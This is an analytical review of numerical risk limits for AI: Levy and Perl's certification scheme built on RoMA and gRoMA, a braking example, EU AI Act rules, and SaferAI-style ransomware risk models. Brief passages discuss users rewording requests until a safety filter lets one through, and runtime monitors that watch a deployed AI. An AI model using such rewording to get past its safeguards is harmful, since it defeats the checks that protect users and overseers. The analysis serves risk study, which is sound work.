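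The order of the stages matters because a developer who has seen the results could choose a threshold that its system already meets. The test doesn't require access to the network's internal values. An authority without AI specialists could hire a laboratory to repeat it, including after every major update. Levy and Perl contrast this with the records that companies now keep of their safety procedures, which contain no claim about the system that a test could refute. They also doubt that human supervisors can make up for missing tests, because people who oversee fast automated decisions tend to go along with them.

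They have evidence that ordinary benchmarks are a poor substitute. In earlier work by Stanovsky, Perl and others, small changes in the format of a request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases. Regulators who approved a model based on one wording would therefore know little about how it responds to others.

Levy and Perl's main precedent is aviation, but it supports only part of their proposal. They would assign a number to the software itself, which the aviation industry declined to do with DO-178.

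He and colleagues make a similar case for robots and driverless cars. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that such a system is safe in every scenario. Instead, they propose "provable probabilistic safety", meaning a proof that the average failure rate is below a threshold θ. In simplified form, it is enough to show that

failure rate in the sample + sampling error + system error + environment error < θ

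The system error is how much the failure rate changes because of differences between the simulated vehicle and the real one. The environment error is how much it changes because of differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones. Suppose the threshold θ is 10⁻⁶ and a simulated car completes 46 million scenarios without a failure. At 99% confidence, the sampling error is then at most 10⁻⁷. But if the simulator leaves out reflections on wet roads, and these cause a failure in one real scenario out of 100,000, the environment error is 10⁻⁵, which is ten times the threshold. Running more simulations would not reduce it.

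He and his colleagues would also use formal proofs for the scenarios simple enough to allow them, and sampling for the rest. Developers could then lower θ gradually as they improve the system. This is a sound account of what a proof would have to contain, but he and his colleagues acknowledge that the two modelling errors are hard to calculate. Without them, a developer has only the sampling error, which is the easiest to calculate.

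### How RoMA and gRoMA work

For the second stage, Levy and Perl rely on two existing tools. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), which Levy and Katz (2021) presented in *RoMA*, estimates how often small random disturbances make a network misclassify one particular image. Simply counting the errors would take too many samples if they are very rare, so RoMA measures how close the network comes to an error and extrapolates:

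1. The tester takes an image and creates, for example, 1,000 randomly disturbed copies, changing no input value by more than a fixed amount.
2. The network gives each copy a confidence score for every possible label. RoMA records the highest score of any wrong label.
3. A statistical test checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, RoMA rescales them with a standard formula and tests them again. If they fail again, it returns no result.
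4. RoMA calculates how many standard deviations lie between the average score and a chosen confidence threshold, and reads the probability of exceeding the threshold from the normal curve.

In one example, the wrong-label scores have an average of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, and the confidence threshold is 0.6. The distance is

(0.6 − 0.499) / 0.059 = 1.71 standard deviations

Levy and Katz give 1.741, presumably from unrounded figures, and obtain a 95.9% probability that the score stays below the threshold, so the estimated failure rate is 4.1%. Their paper also uses the symbol δ, but for the confidence threshold of 0.6 rather than the authority's failure probability.

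The scores of all labels add up to 1, so the network always outputs a wrong label that scores above 0.5. By the same normal curve, this happens for about 49% of the disturbed copies, but RoMA counts only the 4.1% in which the wrong label scores above the confidence threshold of 0.6. Levy and Katz justify this by assuming that a safety-critical system warns its operator when its confidence is low. A warning would be of little use with an emergency brake, which has perhaps a second to act.

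Levy and Katz tested RoMA on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images produced normally distributed scores without rescaling. After rescaling, RoMA returned a result for 90.5% of the images in the comparison of categories. The estimated failure rate ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats. Levy and Katz suggest that an authority could set separate limits for different categories, such as a stricter one for stop signs than for parking signs, which is a useful idea whether or not the normal distribution is a good model for the scores.

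RoMA's result applies to the surroundings of a single image. The second tool, gRoMA (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023), extends it to a whole category, such as aircraft. The tester draws sample images from the category, discards those that the network misclassifies, runs RoMA on the rest and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far this average may be from the true value for the category.

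With 100 images per category, gRoMA gave robustness scores from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aircraft. The network's accuracy on ordinary test images was 93.7%, so it misclassified about one in sixteen undisturbed images. gRoMA does not count these errors. The aircraft images all showed one type, the Airbus A320-200, so Levy and colleagues expected a high score for that category. An authority could not apply that score to aircraft in general.

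The margin of error was five percentage points, over fifty times the estimated failure rate of 0.09% for aircraft. Levy and colleagues put the chance that the true failure rate exceeds the estimate by more than this margin at less than 0.16% in every category. But Hoeffding's inequality requires a range that contains every possible result, which for probabilities is 0 to 1. With that range and 100 images, the inequality gives an upper bound of 61% on this chance. The researchers got their much lower figure by assuming that results stay within five standard deviations of the average, which again relies on the normal curve.

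### Agreement with exact counts

Levy and Perl point to a comparison in which RoMA came within one percentage point of the exact answer. In that study, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, used a program that divides the range of possible inputs into ever smaller regions until it can classify each as safe or unsafe. Adding up the unsafe regions gives the exact failure rate. These are three of the six networks for which the program finished within 24 hours:

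| Network | Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model_5_09 | 10.60% | 9.64% |
| Model_2_56 | 55.44% | 54.44% |
| Model_5_95 | 95.35% | 95.41% |

The agreement is good, but these were small artificial networks that failed at least 10% of the time. One percentage point is ten million times the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹, so the comparison doesn't test RoMA's accuracy for rare failures. In the study, the exact count ran out of time on all five networks from ACAS Xu, a family of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, although Levy and Perl cite ACAS Xu as an example of networks small enough for exact counting.

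The researchers also compared estimates for two language models that sort film reviews into positive and negative, replacing single letters to imitate typing errors. The robustness estimates, 94.44% and 93.94%, were close to the exact figures of 94.61% and 93.84%, although the scores were not normally distributed even after rescaling. Sampling works well here because the models' errors are common.

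### The braking example

To illustrate the procedure, Levy and Perl describe a car's emergency brake that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. They adopt the aviation limit and set δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. They then divide this limit among several kinds of disturbance, which they call risk budgeting:

Σ ωᵢ P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

Here εᵢ is one kind of disturbance, P(failure | εᵢ) is the probability of failure when it is present, and ωᵢ is the share of operation in which it occurs. The three kinds considered are glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, which is always present.

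They give no exposure figures for glare and scratches, so suppose the camera faces glare 5% of the time and has a scratched lens 1% of the time. If each disturbance may use a third of the budget, the failure probability can be at most 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ from noise, 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ in glare and 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ with a scratched lens. This gives engineers a separate target for each disturbance and shows them where more protection is worth the money.

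However, the sum has no term for glare on a scratched lens, where the scratches scatter the light. If glare and scratches are independent, they occur together 0.05% of the time. If the network then misses one pedestrian in ten, the combination adds 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the total, 50,000 times the whole budget. An engineer would have to add it as a fourth disturbance.

Levy and Perl write that the example produces a "concrete, auditable certificate", but they do not report the number of images, a measured failure rate or the result of the test. They say that a full validation would need a real system. The arithmetic may explain why a certificate for 10⁻⁹ would be hard to obtain.

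They propose to calculate the sample size in advance with Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent results between 0 and 1, the chance that the true average exceeds the measured one by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). To keep this chance below α, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2t²)

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01. The margin t can't be larger than δ, because even a perfect test result plus the margin has to stay within the limit. With t = 10⁻⁹, the tester needs 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. The formula for failure-free tests gives only 4.6 × 10⁹. At a million images per second, the failure-free test would take 77 minutes and the test based on Hoeffding's inequality 73,000 years.

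The difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality also covers results that vary widely, so it doesn't take into account that failures are rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and could lead developers to abandon safe systems. They say developers can calculate n beforehand, for example for 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but don't give the result themselves. An authority that wanted to use their scheme should choose the failure-free test.

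Even that test would have to use independent images. A tester can easily make 4.6 billion disturbed copies of 10,000 photographs, but the copies would still show only 10,000 scenes. If the network fails on a kind of scene that isn't among them, more copies won't reveal it.

RoMA's extrapolation could reduce the number of samples, but only by assuming that the scores follow a normal curve beyond the range that has been checked. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point six standard deviations above the average, while the highest of 1,000 samples is typically a little over three standard deviations above it. Suppose that one disturbance in a million makes the network fail completely. There is a 99.9% chance that the 1,000 samples include no such disturbance, so the scores can pass the test for normality and RoMA can still give a probability of 10⁻⁹, which is a thousand times too low. Levy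 and Perl admit that a narrow weakness of this kind would lead to a false certificate.

The limit and the measurement also have different units. The authority's δ is a rate per hour, while gRoMA estimates a probability per disturbed image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If every image with a missed pedestrian counted as a failure, a probability of 10⁻⁹ per image would mean 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. The failure-free test would then need 1.7 × 10¹⁴ images to support the hourly limit. Counting failures this way would be much too strict, because a car can miss a pedestrian in one image and still brake in time. It could also be too lenient, because gRoMA leaves out every pedestrian whom the network misses in the original photograph.

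### What a model of the whole car would add

Failing to brake is a per-demand failure, because it does harm only when there is something to brake for. To convert between the two units, an engineer has to know how often a pedestrian steps in front of the car, how many misses in a row delay braking too long, and whether another sensor can trigger the brake. A whole-system model contains this information.

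Suppose a pedestrian steps into the car's path once every 1,000 hours. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the car may fail to brake in at most one encounter in a million. If a camera and a radar can each trigger the brake, and each misses one encounter in 1,000 independently of the other, the car just meets the limit. A tester can check each sensor's miss rate with 4,600 encounters without a miss.

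But if one camera miss in 100 has a cause that also blinds the radar, such as very heavy rain, the car fails in at least one encounter in 100,000, ten times the limit. Checking the pair directly would take 4.6 million encounters without a joint miss. That is impossible on a test track but possible in a simulator, provided that the simulated rain affects both sensors as real rain does.

The model would also include unnecessary braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. Levy and Perl apply gRoMA to the category "pedestrian detected". A network that reported a pedestrian in every image would get a perfect score in that test, but the car would be undrivable. In a model with both hazards, the engineer would see that the network had replaced one with the other.

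Levy and Perl add a safety monitor that detects when conditions leave the approved domain and brings the car to a safe stop. Their certificate depends on this monitor but does not include the probability that it fails. In a model of the whole car, the monitor would be another component with its own failure modes, and a model checker could search for cases in which fog causes both the network and the monitor to err at the same time.

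### Objections to numerical limits

Critics of numerical limits worry about false precision. A certified risk of 10⁻⁹ looks like a measurement, even if it rests mostly on assumptions about a normal curve and a simulator. Reviewers of the 1975 reactor study complained for similar reasons that it understated uncertainty.

Levy and Perl reply that a numerical claim can at least be refuted, because anyone can repeat the test against the same δ and ε. This holds only if failures are frequent enough to appear in the test. If a system certified for 10⁻⁹ really failed at a rate of 10⁻⁷, a repeat test with a million images would find no failures nine times out of ten. For a limit of 10⁻⁴, 46,000 tests are enough, and a system ten times worse than its certificate would almost certainly fail them. The objection is therefore convincing against limits far below what tests can measure, but much less so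 against moderate limits for single components.

Levy and Perl welcome a cycle in which developers retrain a failed network and submit it again, but each attempt gives a system over the limit another chance to pass. A test at 99% confidence passes about one in a hundred systems that are just over the limit. If a developer submitted ten such versions, there would be a 9.6% chance that at least one passed. The authority would have to count the attempts and demand more evidence each time.

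The choice of δ is also a value judgment that engineers cannot derive from data. Levy and Perl agree, and they see an advantage in their scheme's requirement that somebody make this judgment openly, before the test. They compare it to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some deaths in return for mobility. Under Article 9, somebody must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, but the provider may keep the reasons in its files.

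Setting a risk limit openly doesn't necessarily make it well founded. The aviation limit came from the accident record of airliners, and Levy and Perl apply it to a car's brake without explaining why it fits. They concede that many uses of AI have no such record and that no major jurisdiction has yet held the public debate they call for. He et al. take a threshold for driverless cars from a survey, a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", which only half of the respondents found acceptable. Pedestrians who never ride in a driverless car would share the risk.

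An average can also hide differences in risk between groups. Suppose the limit is one missed pedestrian in 10,000, and one pedestrian in 100 uses a wheelchair. A network that misses one wheelchair user in 1,000 and one other pedestrian in 11,000 just meets the limit, but the risk to wheelchair users is eleven times as high. Article 9 requires providers to consider vulnerable groups. Numerical limits could also do this if an authority set a separate one for each group, as Levy and Katz suggest for traffic signs.

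Numerical limits are least suitable for harms to rights. The AI Act counts a breach of fundamental rights as a serious incident, alongside death and serious injury. Rejecting a job applicant because of her ethnicity is no more lawful if a recruitment program does it only once in 10,000 applications. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis, instead uses proportionality, weighing the safeguards against the harm in each situation.

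Mistakes in hiring are also harder to count than mistakes in detecting pedestrians in photographs, because nobody has a list of which applicants deserved the job. RoMA avoids this problem by testing only whether small changes to the input alter the answer. A program that rejected every woman, however she worded her application, would get a perfect score. Levy and Perl state that their certificate doesn't cover fairness, although they introduce their proposal with decisions about loans and criminal investigations.

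Numbers can still help protect rights if authorities use them to detect violations rather than to permit them. Rejection rates for men and women with similar qualifications can reveal discrimination that no single applicant could prove. Authorities could then require a provider to keep the difference between those rates below a limit, while still holding it responsible for each unlawful decision.

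Most of the stand-alone systems that come under Articles 9 and 15 in December 2027 are of this kind, in fields such as employment, education and migration. An exception is AI used as a safety component in electricity, gas or water supply, where engineers can define a hazard and count failures. Cars and aircraft suit numerical limits at least as well, but the authorities that approve them make that decision.

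## Risk estimates for general-purpose AI: 2023 to 2026

Researchers have recently begun to estimate how likely general-purpose AI systems are to cause harm and how much they could cause. They have borrowed fault trees, event trees and expert estimates from older industries, where the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the model for such work, but the methods transfer only in part. An emergency brake has one job, so an authority can define what counts as a failure and how often it may happen. A large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, can do many different jobs, such as writing a cover letter, repairing a program or explaining a medical result. As an agent, it can also carry out a whole task with tools such as a web browser.

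### What does not transfer

A failure probability applies to stated conditions, such as a taxiway in daylight. General-purpose models have no such operating domain, and Khlaaf argues that this makes their risk impossible to evaluate, because nobody can work through all the possible uses. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. She would therefore require a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model. This is sensible advice for a hospital or bank buying a model, but it helps less with criminal misuse, which falls outside the intended uses.

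Khlaaf also names two limits on borrowing from software safety. First, assessors have to decide how much risk of a given harm is tolerable, but AI models fail in new and partly random ways that nobody can quantify as engineers do for control systems. Second, many techniques that give engineers confidence in software, such as formal proof and thorough testing, don't work on these models or have no equivalent yet. Integrity levels have the same problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

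She published this argument in March 2023, before any of the three methods described below existed. Researchers have since estimated some of the risks numerically, so the dispute about her first limit is now about whether those estimates are sound.

The analyst's list of failure modes is another weak point. A model checker can prove that a backup system is safe against six failure modes because the engineer listed all six. Classical risk assessment depends on such a list, as Jackson and colleagues point out, but a language model in an open-ended setting can fail in ways that hide the error, since a wrong answer may read as fluently as a right one.

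People also adapt to a system's weaknesses, unlike the wear that makes a valve fail. Suppose a safety filter stops 99 of every 100 wordings of a harmful request. A user who tries one wording at random has a 1% chance of getting past it. A user who tries 100 unrelated wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then post it online for anyone to use.

Finally, copies of a model share its faults, so a second copy checking the first one's work will often miss the same errors. Separately written programs likewise often fail on the same hard inputs. Agents that work together can also influence one another, so an assessor can't simply multiply their failure probabilities.

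### Risk levels in place of exact probabilities

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment to these conditions in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). As Jackson and colleagues describe the method, assessors examine what the system can do, what knowledge it contains, what its setting allows it to do, and which areas of life it could affect, rather than starting from a list of failed parts. For each aspect in these four categories, they consider harm from competence, such as persuasive writing that helps a fraudster, and harm from incompetence, such as a miscalculated dose that injures a patient.

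The assessors then trace how such a weakness or ability could lead to harm in society. They work forwards from the system, as in an FMEA, and backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote the formula that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest for the probability of a harmful scenario:

P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

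The probabilities come from the assessors' judgment, guided by standard scales, because there are no failure records. Assessors choose a probability band instead of an exact value, and the bands span orders of magnitude. They combine the band with a severity grade, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to get one of ten risk levels.

Wide bands accurately reflect what the assessors know, but multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. If an assessor puts the three factors at 0.1 to 1, 0.01 to 0.1 and 0.001 to 0.01, the product is between one in a million and one in a thousand. That range may be enough to rank one scenario above another, but a regulator with a limit of one in 100,000 could not tell whether the system meets it.

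The method also requires assessors to record their assumptions and trace uncertainty through the analysis, so that others can find the weak points. Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, call the method robust and defensible. They base this judgment on how systematic the procedure is, not on a comparison of its risk levels with harm that later occurred. Murray and colleagues warn that such a systematic search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

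### A ransomware attack, step by step

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the organisation SaferAI, chose depth over coverage. For cyberattacks, they found 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, and they selected a small set using past incidents and expert advice. For each scenario, they estimate

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

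They do this first for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, and then for increasingly capable AI systems. The difference between the results is the risk that AI adds.

A companion study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In one of them, a criminal group of about ten people with about $1 million attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees. It steals and encrypts a firm's data and demands a ransom, hoping for about $100,000 on average. Without AI, the group has these chances of success at the steps for which the researchers also estimated the effect of AI:

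| Step | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Enter the firm's network | 60% |
| Run its own software there | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Spread to other computers | 65% |
| Encrypt the data | 80% |
| Obtain a ransom | about 30% |

An attack has to succeed at every step, as with the inputs of an AND gate. The group therefore encrypts the data in

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.80 = 10.9%

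of its attempts and obtains a ransom in about 3.3%. Any further steps that nearly always succeed would lower both figures a little.

To estimate harm, we also need the number of groups, how many attempts they make and the damage they cause. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 50 such groups, each makes 40 attempts a year, and a firm whose data they encrypt spends $200,000 on recovery whether or not it pays the ransom. The 2,000 attempts would lead to about 218 encrypted firms and 66 ransoms. Recovery would cost $43.7 million and the ransoms, at $100,000 each, would come to $6.6 million, so the expected harm would be about $50 million a year.

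Now suppose AI raises the probability of entering a network to 70% and that of running software there to 60%. It also attracts 25 more groups and lets every group make 60 attempts. Each attempt becomes 1.4 times as likely to end in successful encryption, and the number of attempts rises from 2,000 to 4,500, so the expected harm more than triples, to about $158 million. The growth in attempts contributes more to this increase than the better technique does, and a test of the AI's hacking skill alone would not measure that growth.

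### Where the estimates come from

Murray and colleagues based the figures without AI on police reports, case studies and statistics from security companies, and had an expert review each model. Such data have large gaps because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation.

Nobody has data on how an AI's ability changes each of these figures, so the researchers asked experts. The researchers used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked how likely a group with full access to an AI would be to succeed at a given step if a particular task were the hardest that the AI could solve reliably. Each expert estimated ten figures at five levels of difficulty, making 50 estimates, then discussed them with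 the other experts and revised them.

The researchers approached 43 experts. Nine took part, and they assessed only the ransomware scenario described above. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to play five different security experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying two estimates that are each 70% too low gives a total about eleven times too low. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total harm than the model did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

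The five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. Murray and colleagues say this could reflect genuine agreement or a lack of diversity. A lack of diversity seems likely, because all five were copies of the same model.

### How the uncertainty reaches the total

For each factor, each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the true value lies within that range. The researchers fit a curve to each set of answers. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves, and calculates the total. The researchers can use the resulting range of totals to estimate, for example, the probability that the expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion.

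For quantities without a natural upper limit, the fitted curve has the average

(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. The highest value can have a surprisingly large influence. Suppose the damage from an attack is most likely $100,000 but could be anything from almost zero to $2 million. The average is $400,000. If an estimator keeps the same best guess but lowers the maximum to $200,000, the average falls to $100,000, although nothing about the typical attack has changed.

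In two of the study's nine scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the expected harm. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those for the figures without AI, which lowered the averages. A reader who saw only the final chart might conclude that AI makes espionage less dangerous.

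The steps of an attack also depend on one another. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each succeeds with probability 0.9 against the careless half of firms and 0.1 against the careful half. Each step then succeeds half the time on average. Treating the steps as independent would imply that all five succeed in 3% of attacks, but the true figure is 30%, almost entirely because of the careless firms. Murray and colleagues reduce this error by asking for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded, which would give 23% in this example.

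The model treats the number of attackers and their success rate as independent, although more criminals would probably attempt attacks if they succeeded more often. It also leaves out new defences and assumes that attackers can get around an AI's safeguards. The simulated range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average but does not cover rare disasters or unforeseen kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

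### Checks without a record of harm

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of 2025 increased the expected harm. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs. This is plausible, since language models write good emails, but neither benchmark tests whether an AI can deceive people. The benchmark scores therefore provided little evidence about that part of the scenario, and the result depended on what the estimator already believed about phishing.

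The researchers tested parts of their procedure. Before sending one security expert twelve probabilities to review, they replaced three with false values. He objected to all three, but the other nine could still be wrong in ways that he would not notice. In another test, the language model's answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points depending on whether it received scores from Cybench or BountyBench. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and the human experts made mistakes too. One predicted that AI would cut a risk factor to a third of its starting value, apparently because the expert had overlooked that value.

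Like other safety models, these have not been tested against real outcomes. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyber tasks. They also suggest monitoring security companies' statistics. For example, one of their models predicts a large increase in ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, and they expect security companies would notice it. But attackers use several AI models at once, and those AI models keep improving, so it would be hard to tell which ability caused a change.

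For now, the companion study advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. It is more useful for finding where experts disagree. If two experts' totals differ tenfold, they can check whether the difference comes from the number of attackers or the damage, then look for evidence on that point.

### Updating the estimate during use

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose to monitor a single AI system after its release and keep revising the estimate of its risk. They define risk as expected harm over a given period:

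R = Σ L(ω) p(ω)

Here ω is one possible outcome, L(ω) is the harm it causes and p(ω) is its probability. If a day's use causes a loss of $10,000 with probability 1 in 1,000 and a loss of $50 million with probability 1 in a million, the expected harm is $10 + $50, or $60 a day. CENTRY divides the total among three sources (the system's data, hardware and models) and gives each a risk budget.

Because the monitor can't observe the harm or its probability directly, it predicts how the system and its surroundings will interact next and compares the prediction with what happens. If they differ a lot, it revises its estimates of the condition of the data, hardware and models. It can then change how the system uses them, much as an operator might stop using a suspect data source.

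The first probabilities come from ratings of the components, and the monitor updates them with Bayesian statistics. A simplified case shows the principle. Suppose there is an 80% chance that nothing is wrong, a 10% chance of a fault in the data and a 10% chance of a fault in the model. The system then does something unexpected that is five times as likely under either fault as in normal operation. The probabilities become

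| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | 80% | 44% |
| Fault in the data | 10% | 28% |
| Fault in the model | 10% | 28% |

The monitor's evidence now justifies an alarm but doesn't show which component to replace. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge this. They describe the division into three sources as a working allocation and don't claim that behaviour alone can reveal the true cause. The monitor can learn from the records of earlier incidents whose cause investigators have established.

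CENTRY represents uncertainty with a probability distribution for each source, which narrows or widens as evidence arrives. This is an advantage over an estimate that stays the same while the system changes. Banerjee and Raju support the method with an illustrative example and mathematical proofs, including some about false alarms and how soon the monitor detects a change. The proofs hold under stated assumptions, and testing in use is needed to find out whether a real chatbot meets them.

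Unexpected behaviour is also an imperfect sign of danger. A system that gives the same harmful advice every day becomes easy to predict, so the monitor may stop reacting to it unless somebody reports the harm. And if a disaster has never happened, daily use provides little evidence about its probability. CENTRY therefore seems better at detecting that a system has changed than at estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

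### Numbers, categories and firm limits

Because the numbers are so uncertain, some assessors prefer words or grades, which are hard to mistake for measured failure rates. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, accept that numerical estimates are not always feasible or appropriate. They cite the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which scores likelihood and impact on standard scales so that the government can compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

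Like Levy and Perl, Murray and colleagues defend numerical estimates because evidence can refute them. Almost any outcome would fit a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cybercrime, but far fewer would fit a forecast of a tenfold increase. As with limits on failure rates, this argument is convincing for frequent events such as ransomware attacks but much weaker for a disaster that nobody expects more than once a century. For such disasters, a broad category with a written explanation is probably more informative than a percentage.

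Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors all combine estimates of probability with firm requirements for the worst events. In aviation, for example, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. They want the same combination for AI. But a firm requirement needs proof that the system meets it, and developers can't yet provide this for models whose inner workings they don't understand. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved.

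In the meantime, a developer can set firm limits on what an agent can access. An agent without access to a bank account can't empty it, whatever the model has learned. Proving this involves checking ordinary software and permissions, which engineers know how to do. But the proof holds only if the agent is properly isolated, so somebody has to test that it can't gain access by another route.

### What the EU code of practice asks

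In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice to help companies follow the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. Its chapter on safety and security is for providers of the most advanced models, those that could cause large-scale harm. The code asks these providers to model the risks and estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may express the estimates in numbers, categories or both.

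The code calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues note that it does not define them and that experts have not agreed on any. A company could therefore use a ten-level matrix, a simulation of ransomware losses or a written description of scenarios, and defend its choice as the best available.

A company that signs the code must also set acceptance criteria and justify them. The criteria are normally measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the company's model has not yet reached. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities and may also include estimates of risk. The company must allow a safety margin, and it may not simply proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable. As under the Act's high-risk rules, the authorities don't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

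A tier might begin at the point where a model can solve most of the tasks in a hacking benchmark. A company can measure this quickly, but the result doesn't measure the expected damage. If society were willing to accept $100 million of additional damage a year, someone would have to work out which benchmark score corresponds to that amount. Murray and colleagues try to do this, but the estimates from their human and simulated experts differ by more than a factor of ten, so the same score could correspond to damage well below the limit or far above it.

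### Open problems in 2026

Jackson and colleagues based their September 2026 report on a workshop with 22 experts and their own later analysis. They cover misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, along with some ways people could lose control of AI. They leave out discrimination and job losses. Several of them helped develop the methods they discuss, which gives them detailed knowledge of the problems but also a stake in the field's growth.

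They sort the open problems into five groups. One is the structure of the models: which data to use, how to connect the parts, and whether to combine several models of the same risk. Another is scope, because nine detailed scenarios can't represent all cybercrime, but thousands of shallow ones would be impossible to estimate well. Adding up the scenarios doesn't give the total risk, since some attacks would be counted twice and others not at all.

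The third group is about evidence, including how to question experts and how to combine their answers with test results. The fourth is about validation and updating. An estimate from 2025 assumes a certain level of AI ability and certain defences, so somebody has to track those assumptions and withdraw the estimate when they no longer hold. This is more pressing than in nuclear engineering, where a reactor's design may stay the same for decades.

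The last group concerns institutions, and better mathematics won't resolve it. A developer knows its model best but has a commercial interest in a low estimate. An outside assessor is more independent but may not get the necessary access. Publishing a detailed model of an attack could also help attackers. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation, different levels of disclosure for different readers, and permanent institutions to maintain the risk models. Touzet and colleagues outline a possible division of labour in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave the choice of those limits to policymakers.
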